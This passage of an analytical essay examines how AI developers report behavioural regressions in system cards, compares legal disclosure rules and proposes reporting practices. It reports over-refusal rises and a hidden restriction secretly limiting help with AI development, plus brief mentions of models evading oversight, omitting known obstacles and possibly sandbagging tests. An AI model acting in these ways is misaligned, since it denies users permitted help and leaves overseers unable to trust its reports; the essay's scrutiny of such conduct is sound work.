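The overview would have been better with a number, such as the compliance rate in an appendix that OpenAI added to the card on 22 September. When researchers told the models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capitals, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length.

OpenAI also left out a rise in needless refusals on harmless biology prompts, from 11 to 22 in every 1,000. Astra did worse on SecureBio's test of harmless requests too. The seventh point says Astra avoids unnecessary refusals to harmless requests, which may be true overall, but a biologist choosing between the models would want to know about these results. OpenAI could have added them there in one sentence.

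The Astra card's change log is also worth copying. It has six dated entries from September. OpenAI used one to disclose that it had removed a chart that might confuse readers. Without the log, someone who had quoted the first version could not tell whether they had copied a number wrongly or OpenAI had changed it. But the log doesn't give the old values of the corrected health scores, so readers need a saved copy to see how large the error was.

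Corrections to the system card should also be made in the announcement. The card opens with a copy of the safety overview, and the copy's point on alignment includes a sentence about the limits of the tests that the separate post lacks. OpenAI probably added it on 9 September, when it expanded the card's discussion of those limits. People who read only the post would have missed it.

### Objections to naming regressions

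The proposed text for August is only 40 words long, though some people will object that announcements are already too long. OpenAI's announcement had room for it, since it uses several hundred words on two models' answers to a question about cycling across San Francisco without getting wet. A release with 20 significant regressions would need a longer passage, but its readers would have more reason to want one.

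A second worry is that a list of weaknesses helps people who want to misuse the model. For gore and erotica this risk is small, because anyone can find out what a chatbot will write by asking it, and OpenAI published the scores in the card on the same day. The worry is more serious for weapons and hacking, where a precise description of a gap could save an attacker a lot of work. There, the developer can report the category, direction and size of the change while withholding the prompts and methods. OpenAI follows a similar rule for its safeguards, publishing a summary and reserving for an internal report any details that might help attackers. If even the category would reveal an open gap, the developer should fix the gap before launch or disclose it as soon as a fix is in place.

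Disclosing a weakness can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, because a rival that hides a similar one may get better headlines. After OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* called this one of the model's most controversial characteristics. The Next Web's headline was "OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight". The same article notes that, according to the Financial Times, the launch came ahead of a planned stock-market listing, when bad publicity is especially unwelcome.

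Neither article shows that Astra lost customers, and The Next Web advised reading the benchmark results and the disclosure together, which a good announcement makes possible. Staying silent is also a risk, because researchers and journalists read system cards, and a regression they find looks worse than one the developer announced. A developer that discloses more than its rivals may still be at a disadvantage, but a common disclosure standard would remove most of that disadvantage.

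Coverage of Astra also supports the objection that announcements will cause alarm over small effects. eWeek reported that OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, but the overview only uses the word "decreased". A journalist could also turn Sol's gore score of 0.765 into a claim that a quarter of its violent stories break the rules, even though OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult.

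Developers can prevent much of this by publishing an estimate of the live rate beside the test score. OpenAI's July forecast was a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. That is hard to sensationalise but also hard to dismiss, since it means 200,000 more such responses in every billion, and OpenAI reports a billion weekly users.

An older baseline would also have helped. Sol did worse on sexual content than the June model but better than GPT-5.5 Instant did at its launch. OpenAI could have put both comparisons in the announcement.

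## What laws and reporting standards require

The EU, California and New York all have rules on what developers must disclose when they release or change a powerful model, but these rules are mainly about disasters such as biological attacks. A developer can comply with all of them without telling the public that it has loosened its policy on erotica. OpenAI chose to publish its scores for gore and sexual content with the August 2026 update.

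### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed all of it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

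The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The most relevant rules are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text for the most advanced models. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model's "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. In the report, the company must explain how the model differs from its other models, how it intends the model to behave and why the risks are acceptable. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples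 of inputs and outputs from each test. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which resembles the condition for reversal in the disclosure table proposed above.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. One of the chapter's examples is further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog, but the changelog describes changes to the report and may not list every change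 to the model.

Retraining doesn't normally turn an existing model into a new one. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises Commission guidelines that treat a provider's later fine-tuning as part of the original model's lifecycle, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* confirms that the provider's duties cover changes after release. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore probably count as a change to a model already on the market. A higher rate of gore would not by itself require a new report, because it would hardly affect the argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

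All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also consider whether other risks are systemic. The chapter's examples include public mental health, violent or hateful content, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

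Gory fiction almost certainly fails the first condition, since much weaker models can write it. Self-harm is harder to classify, because a chatbot with a billion weekly users can affect public mental health on a huge scale, but a weak model can also give a suicidal person terrible advice. A developer could reasonably argue that the chapter doesn't cover a regression on self-harm, and the AI Office could reasonably disagree. The experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to make clear that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

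The part of the report most likely to cover an ordinary behaviour policy is the description of intended behaviour, which has to list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. Read literally, this requirement would cover erotica if the developer forbids it, so loosening that rule would change the list. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the description needs to cover only behaviour that significantly affects systemic risks, because its purpose is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards match those risks. On this reading, a developer could leave out its rule on erotica. Chan still expects the remaining rules to be precise. For example, a rule against helping to build bombs should make clear whether the model may give general information about them.

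The Code goes further than either state law on comparisons. A signatory estimates each systemic risk separately and shows how its test scores compare across versions of the model. However, the Code doesn't require the comparison to include the version users had immediately before the update, or require the company to hold the grader and policy fixed.

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. A signatory publishes a summary only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

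Companies that build on a model have somewhat better access. Under the Code's other relevant chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories update their documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model's release. They are only encouraged to publish it, but companies that build on the model can request more information when they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer normally has 14 days to answer. The maker of a homework app could plausibly use this right to ask whether a new version writes more gore.

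According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the EU will also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban can deter serious failures, but anyone comparing two versions of a chatbot still needs test results.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

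A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. A large developer could therefore count a jump in biological knowledge as a substantial modification, but not a new willingness to write erotica.

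All frontier developers have to state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may put all of this in a system card. The restrictions on use might mention sexual content, but developers don't have to compare them with the previous version's restrictions or show how well the model follows them.

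The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly everything in an ordinary disallowed-content test. To meet it, a model would have to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 100 suicides in separate conversations, those deaths would not qualify.

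Two other provisions would be useful if they covered everyday behaviour. One requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The other prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it doesn't apply to a claim that a model is "safer" when only its scores for gore and self-harm have got worse, although general consumer-protection law may.

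New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the same trigger for a report and the same list of contents. One difference is that large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their safety frameworks.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law gives rulemaking authority to a new state office. The office already has a registration system for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office might eventually clarify what "substantially modified" means. It is less likely to require scores for sexual content, because the law is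 about catastrophic harm. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts this focus with that of most state AI laws, which address bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Release, a material change to the case for acceptable risk, and usually six months | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Same as SB 53, from January 2027 |
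| Sexual content, gore and self-harm | Only where the risk is systemic | No required results | No required results |
| Results split by category | By systemic risk | Not required | Not required |
| Comparison with earlier version | Across model versions, for systemic risks | Not required | Not required |
| Who can read it | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Everyone | Everyone |

Other state laws fill some of the gaps. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois among the states that have enacted frontier-AI laws. California's SB 243 (2025), a separate law on companion chatbots, requires operators to publish their protocol for dealing with suicidal users. An operator can do this without comparing two versions of its model.

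### Voluntary reporting standards

Splitting results by category, known as disaggregated reporting, predates today's chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to accompany every trained model. It would break down test results by relevant groups, such as age or skin type, and by combinations of groups, because a good overall score can hide poor results for some people. The card would also identify the model's version and describe how it differs from earlier ones.

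One example in the paper compares two versions of a tool that rates how toxic online comments are. The older version did much worse on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" than on others, and the newer version largely eliminated this difference.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says little about rules that change between versions, because it focuses mostly on classifiers. A developer that decides to allow gory fiction changes what counts as a mistake, which is different from a toxicity classifier misjudging a comment. Developers can also publish something called a model card without following the paper's proposal. Google's model cards for Gemini report safety violations separately for text, image and multilingual tests, but not by harm category.

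STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It covers what a test measures, how many items it has, how the developer graded the answers, how uncertain the results are and how they affected the developer's decisions. Most of this would suit a test of self-harm or sexual content just as well. For example, reporting the number of items would have shown whether OpenAI's extremism test really had only 53 prompts. But the main comparison in STREAM is with human performance, which shows how dangerous a capability is, while a user wondering whether an update made ChatGPT worse needs a comparison with the previous model.

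The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but some of that drop may be because the researchers added new indicators and companies.

These totals don't show how well a company reports changes to its models. The first edition, in 2023, had separate indicators for a versioning protocol, a changelog and a policy on retiring old models. A point for a changelog is weak evidence of good reporting, because a company can keep one and still leave out safety changes, as OpenAI did in its note of 28 May 2026. The Index would be more useful for judging this reporting if it checked a sample of changelog entries against the system cards.

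### Separate votes for shareholders

US securities rules bar companies from bundling separate matters into a single shareholder vote. Shareholders who don't attend a company's meeting can vote in advance on a proxy form. Rule 14a-4(a)(3) requires the form to identify each separate matter, "whether or not related to or conditioned on the approval of other matters", and a companion rule gives shareholders a separate choice on each one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to stop companies from tying an unpopular change to a popular one.

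*Greenlight Capital v. Apple* (2013) concerned a single proposal to make several amendments to Apple's articles of incorporation. One amendment made it easier to introduce majority voting for directors. Another removed the board's power to issue preferred stock without shareholder approval, and a third gave Apple's ordinary shares a nominal value. Greenlight, a hedge fund, supported majority voting but wanted Apple to issue preferred stock. Because shareholders had one vote on the whole proposal, Greenlight couldn't support the first amendment without supporting the second.

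Apple argued that the amendments formed one matter, a revision of its articles, and that they all benefited shareholders. Judge Richard Sullivan rejected this argument because the amendments made materially different changes, and putting them in the same document did not make them one matter. Shareholders could also disagree about which ones were good for them, as Greenlight did. Sullivan issued a preliminary injunction on 22 February 2013, days before the meeting, and Apple withdrew the proposal.

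SEC staff later explained that companies may combine matters in one vote if they are "inextricably intertwined". In one of their examples, holders of preferred stock accept a lower dividend in exchange for a change to the date when the company must repay them. Separate votes would make no sense because each term depends on the other.

For a model release, the equivalent question is whether a reasonable user might want one change without the other. Many people would want better answers for suicidal users but not erotica, so these are separate matters. The proxy rule would require separate entries even for changes that pass the relatedness test described earlier, unless the developer could not make the improvement without loosening the policy.

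The comparison fails in several ways. Apple could adopt majority voting without changing its preferred stock, whereas a developer may be unable to remove one behaviour from a trained model. Apple also knew exactly what it was changing, because lawyers had written each amendment. A model can change in ways that nobody planned or noticed, so a duty to list changes is of little use unless the developer also tests for them. Users also don't vote on a new model, so a similar rule for AI could give them a separate description of each change but wouldn't let them accept or reject each one.

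### Composite outcomes in clinical trials

Medical researchers often combine several outcomes, such as death and heart attack, into one composite. This gives them more events to count, so they can detect an effect with fewer patients. The 2022 extension to CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, requires authors to define every component of a composite. Freemantle and colleagues recommended in 2003 that trials also report the result for each component.

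The POISE trial, published in 2008, shows why. It tested metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, in 8,351 patients having surgery that did not involve the heart. The main outcome combined cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal cardiac arrest within 30 days.

| Outcome | Metoprolol | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Non-fatal cardiac arrest | 0.5% | 0.5% |
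| Cardiovascular death | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Death from any cause (not in composite) | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Stroke (not in composite) | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The composite improved because metoprolol prevented heart attacks. Cardiovascular deaths rose, though that difference could be due to chance. Total deaths and strokes, which were outside the composite, both rose significantly in the statistical sense. A doctor who read only the main result would have concluded that the drug helped, although about eight more patients in every 1,000 died.

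For a model release, publishing the scores behind an average may therefore not be enough. The developer also has to report important categories that it left out of the average, such as sexual content involving minors in OpenAI's March card.

Composite measures are easier to interpret in clinical trials than in model tests. A developer can reduce the number of violations by loosening its policy, whereas a death counts as a death under any trial protocol. Patients in a trial also face both theKbenefits and the risks of the drug, so a doctor can weigh them for one person, while a model's gains and losses usually affect different people. A drug also stays the same after its trial, but a developer may update its chatbot again within weeks.

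### Duties that no present rule imposes

For sexual content, violence and self-harm in ordinary chatbot conversations, none of the rules discussed above generally requires a developer to:

- tell users that it has loosened a behaviour policy, or publish the old rule beside the new one
- state whether it intended a change in behaviour
- publish a score for each harm category and name the ones that got worse
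- test the old and new models with the same conversations, grader and policy
- report needless refusals alongside harmful answers
- measure how much of a regression a filter or age check prevents from reaching users
- mention a significant regression in the announcement as well as the system card
- set a condition for reversing the change.

A duty to publish and justify changes to behaviour policies would be the easiest to add. California already gives large developers 30 days to do this for material changes to their safety frameworks, and it could apply the same deadline to behaviour policies. Duties to report test scores are harder to write, because a test named in a law would soon be out of date. A legislature could avoid this by letting developers choose the test, as long as they run it on both the new model and the one it replaces.

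## Checking a published report from outside

Since no law makes developers publish most of this information, outsiders have to work from what developers choose to release. The test conversations are private, but many omissions show up when a reader compares the documents with each other and with those for the previous version. A workable order is:

1. Collect the announcement, the release note, the system card and the policy text, and save a dated copy of each.
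2. List the changes that the developer describes in each document.
3. Compare every row of the card's tables with the previous version, taking both scores from the new card where possible.
4. Look for rows that the developer has dropped, merged or renamed.
5. Check which model is the baseline and whether users had it just before the release.
6. For each worse result, look for a stated intent and a safeguard with a measured effect.
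7. Compare the results with outsiders' tests.

Collecting the right documents takes care because there are so many. In late 2026 OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent cards and addenda, including two on GPT-6 Luna about three weeks apart. One name can also refer to two models. After the 6 August update, ChatGPT's ordinary chats used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the two by month. Anyone who used "GPT-5.6 Sol" in Codex to check the August scores would have tested the July version.

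### OpenAI's July 2026 card, row by row

The July card for GPT-5.6 is a good one to practise on. OpenAI opens it with the six most important things to know, which are mainly about cybersecurity, biology and safeguards. In one, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does. None of the six mentions gore or sexual content.

Further down, OpenAI writes that the new models perform similarly to earlier ones "with the exception of gore", where they did worse, and forecasts the 40% rise in disallowed sexual content described earlier. The six points leave out both of these results, but they also leave out the forecast improvement on mental health, so the omissions weren't all bad news. OpenAI argued that the rate of sexual content remains low and that the rise does not materially change the model's overall risk. That is a fair reason to rank the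 rise below a cyberattack, but a parent or a school would rank it differently.

For gore, a reader would next look for a stated intent and a safeguard. As in the August card, OpenAI states no intent, gives no figure for its extra under-18 protections and names no safeguard for adults.

Empty cells deserve as much attention as low scores. In the table on prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.910 on attacks through search and function calls, compared with 0.697 for GPT-5.4. The table has only a dash for GPT-5.5, the model in between, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.213 gain came with GPT-5.6 Sol.

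A reader should also check how the developer calculated each score. On OpenAI's HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 58.4. OpenAI then adjusts for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. It adds or subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters below or above 2,000. Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters and GPT-5.5's averaged 2,313, which gives

Sol: 55.6 + 2.99 × (2,000 − 1,764) ÷ 500 ≈ 57.0

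GPT-5.5: 58.4 − 2.99 × (2,313 − 2,000) ÷ 500 ≈ 56.5

The adjustment turns a loss of 2.8 points into a gain of 0.5. It is reasonable, and OpenAI prints both versions, but someone who compared a raw score in one card with an adjusted score in another could find either a loss or a gain.

Test conditions can also change. In earlier cards, OpenAI used extra cautionary prompts when testing whether models overwrite users' work, and it trained GPT-5.6 not to need them. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites alone. A reader has to find out whether GPT-5.5's score comes from a test with the prompts before treating that gap as a change in the model.

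A reader can also check whether a developer has followed up on its old forecasts and promises. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast how often the model would produce disallowed content in live use. In July it wrote that its method had changed too much for it to check the forecast fairly, and that it would prioritise such checks in future cards. The July card's contents list had a heading for these forecasts between the difficult prompts and the image tests. The contents list of the October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has no such heading there. OpenAI may have moved the forecasts, but a reader who compares the two lists will know to look for them.

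### Four recent releases compared

The next table applies some of the same questions to one release from each of four developers. It draws on passages that state the main results or describe the testing: the headline points of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, which Mowshowitz reproduces; the harmlessness passage in the executive summary of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 card; the summary of safety results in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash card; and a passage on evaluation and use in xAI's Grok 4.6 card. Anthropic, Google and xAI have since released newer models. A dash means that the item is missing from those passages, though the full card may still include it.

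| | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | xAI, Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse result | "regressions in jailbreak resistance"; "more likely to omit known obstacles" | Undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests "somewhat more often" | Safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly" | – |
| Baseline | GPT-6 Astra, for the omitted obstacles | "recent Claude models" | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – |
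| Deliberate change | "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests" | – | – | – |
| Safeguard or fix | The adjusted boundaries | "safety instructions in the system prompt" | – | – |
| Version tested | – | – | – | "the final deployed checkpoint" |

Three of the developers report a loss in a prominent place, which OpenAI did not do for gore in July. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak regression plainly and adds that the adjustment only partly made up for it. None of the quoted passages includes a measurement of how well a fix works. OpenAI's seven headline points for GPT-6.2 omit sexual content, gore and self-harm, so someone who reads only the headlines can't tell whether those results were unchanged or less important to OpenAI.

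Mowshowitz found one regression in the GPT-6.2 card that is missing from the headlines, slightly lower scores on some tests of biological capability. Lower capability doesn't make a model less safe, so this isn't a loosening. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

Anthropic's card for another model, Claude Opus 5, includes a good, short disclosure of a loosening. It gives the baseline, the new rule, the people affected and the reason in two sentences. Anthropic writes that the safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5 "with one change": users at all access levels may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. It explains that this helps defenders, and that the model still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers use more often.

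An outside reader of the report on Fable 5.2, the newest Claude model of this kind, would first check whether the single-turn results have recovered since Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts safety and alignment fourth of five sections, after performance and science. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts them second to last, just before prices. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains less about missing results in the Fable 5.2 card than about missing thresholds. Scores on biological risk rose but did not reach the level for stricter treatment, and Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have reached it. When a developer calls a regression acceptable, readers can likewise ask what score would have been unacceptable.

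A copy of Google DeepMind's index of model cards, whose latest Gemini entry is from 5 November, includes Gemini 4 Argon but neither Gemini 4 Carbon nor Gemini 4 Neon. Google may not have published those cards, or the copy may predate them, and a reader can't tell which without knowing when the page was saved.

The xAI column is nearly empty partly because of the passage chosen, but xAI's other cards also give outsiders little to compare. The Grok 4.5 card's stated primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. The table in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives only the overall share of harmful requests that the model answered, 7% with reasoning and 5% without. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the test covers serious crimes such as making child sexual abuse material, so a fall for one crime could hide a rise for another. The test does not measure how the models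 handle lawful erotica or gory fiction. But xAI used the same test for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which makes comparisons over time easier than if the test changed at every release.

Four releases are too few to rank the developers. Summaries differ in length, one release may be unusual, and a developer that names more regressions may have a worse model or may just test more and admit more. Readers can't tell from the table which of these explanations apply, or whether the reported results are correct.

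Outside readers sometimes find that a document doesn't exist. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July that xAI had launched Grok 4 with no system card, although the company said it had tested the model internally. The card that xAI eventually published is dated 20 August. Outside readers can also check whether developers keep their own commitments. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, draws on the company's own documents to report that xAI published a safety policy that August and soon broke its terms by releasing Grok Code Fast 1.

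### A hidden restriction in the Fable 5 card

Commentators are useful because few people read a whole card. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reports Jonathon Ready's discovery that Anthropic had added safeguards that made Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, for example at designing training infrastructure. Users would not see when these safeguards were active.

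This change was a tightening, which Anthropic justified by saying that recent models could speed up their own development. But a researcher who got a poor answer could not know whether the model was incapable or had been deliberately limited. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* contrasts the restriction with the cybersecurity and biology filters, where users are notified when a filter is triggered. It objects that the "damaging part" of the safety story was "under the fold" in the card.

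Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, the day after Willison's post. An independent online archive holds a copy of the revised card, including its change log. In one entry, Anthropic explains that certain concerns about the model's welfare "pertain to the prior version of these safeguards". The wording suggests that Anthropic had changed the safeguards as well as their description within days of the launch. A reader without the first version could see that something had changed but couldn't compare the old and new passages.

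Archives matter more when a developer keeps no log of changes. Google DeepMind's index dates the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 26 September 2025, three months after the June edition that reported higher violation rates. Readers need a saved copy of the June edition to check whether the September card still has those figures. An archive may miss a version that was online for a few hours, though, and a rewritten sentence in a card doesn't show that the model behaves differently.

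Safeguards can also change without a new model release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announces a loosening on its own, so it is easy to find and judge. Fable 5 hands some biology questions to a less capable model, and Anthropic reports that the update cut these handovers by about 85%. The company presents this as a reduction in false positives, but the percentage, like any single refusal count, doesn't separate needless handovers from necessary ones.

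### SpeechMap and other tests of contested requests

SpeechMap is a research project that asks models to write contentious speech, such as criticism of a government or an argument on a disputed moral question. Another model judges each answer and, according to dev.ua, records whether the tested model fully met the request, evaded it or refused. SpeechMap publishes all its data and code, so outsiders can read an answer and dispute the verdict, which they can't do with a developer's private test.

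In April 2025 the project found that OpenAI's models had become more reluctant to answer political prompts over time. The new GPT-4.1 models were somewhat more willing, but still less willing than one of OpenAI's 2024 models. Someone who had read only OpenAI's February blog post on the revised Model Spec would have expected the models to become more willing over time.

AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports that Grok 3 answered 96.2% of SpeechMap's prompts, compared with an average of 71.3%. The score measures a model's willingness to answer, not whether its answers are accurate or harmful. The prompts cover political and social speech, and a model that writes fierce satire may still refuse to write erotica.

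SpeechMap has also changed its judge model. It announced the change in the same update that reported Mistral had overtaken xAI as the most willing developer, and it published an analysis of the new judge's effect. Anyone who quotes the ranking should first consult that analysis to check that a change of leader or a trend across the two periods doesn't come from the new judge.

The Future of Free Speech, a research group, put more than 500 prompts to models from eight developers and found that refusals of controversial requests had declined since 2024. Grok 4 was the most open and GPT-5 came second. GPT-5's ranking is consistent with SpeechMap's earlier finding about OpenAI, since the model came out after April 2025. The two projects use different prompts, so their percentages shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

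Outside testers can break down results in ways that developers don't. The Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Material Production Prompts Only* (2026) shows that models consistently refused more requests for political material when they named a place that restricts speech. A developer's average for political requests could stay the same while people in those places got less help. The responses are also hard to grade. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes some refusals as very short and unexplained, while others cited law, policy or safety. Claude Opus 4, for instance, warned that protest material might put people at risk.

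### Repeating a test on the same model

The best-known study of drift, meaning a change in a model's behaviour over time, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks, including 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of these questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction, from 2% to 8%.

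In another of their tests, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers seemed to fall from 97.6% to 2.4% between the March and June versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test did not show that either could tell the difference. A refusal test made up only of harmful requests has the same flaw.

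Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI still offered both dated versions to outside developers. The chatbot that most people use is harder to test. Language models are often proprietary and personalised, give different answers to the same question and change frequently (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Because of personalisation, two testers may not be using the same product, so each should start from a fresh account with memory switched off. Testers should also record the date, the product and the exact model name, and since models change frequently, they should repeat the test on several days before attributing a difference to a release.

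Small tests detect only large changes. Suppose an outsider sends 200 prompts before and after an update, and the model refuses 20% of them the first time. If the two runs count as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) = 0.04

In such a test, a change of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance. The test can show that a chatbot has begun to write erotica, but it can't confirm a 5.6-point drop, from 0.970 to 0.914, on a developer's benchmark. The outsider also lacks the developer's prompts, so a different result may only reflect different questions. If the outsider publishes the new prompts, others can repeat the test, but developers may train on them. The outsider can instead publish half and keep the rest for testing later versions.

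A few organisations get better access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several configurations of the model between 26 October, when SecureBio received access, and the launch on 17 November. With the outside filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity test, whereas previous models had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

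Someone who tested only the finished product would have seen no problem at any stage, while testing only the early variant would have made the released model seem much weaker than it was. xAI's statement that it tested the final deployed version is therefore useful. SecureBio, however, needed OpenAI's consent for access. Its tests covered biological misuse, so they can't confirm or contradict the scores for gore, sexual content or self-harm.
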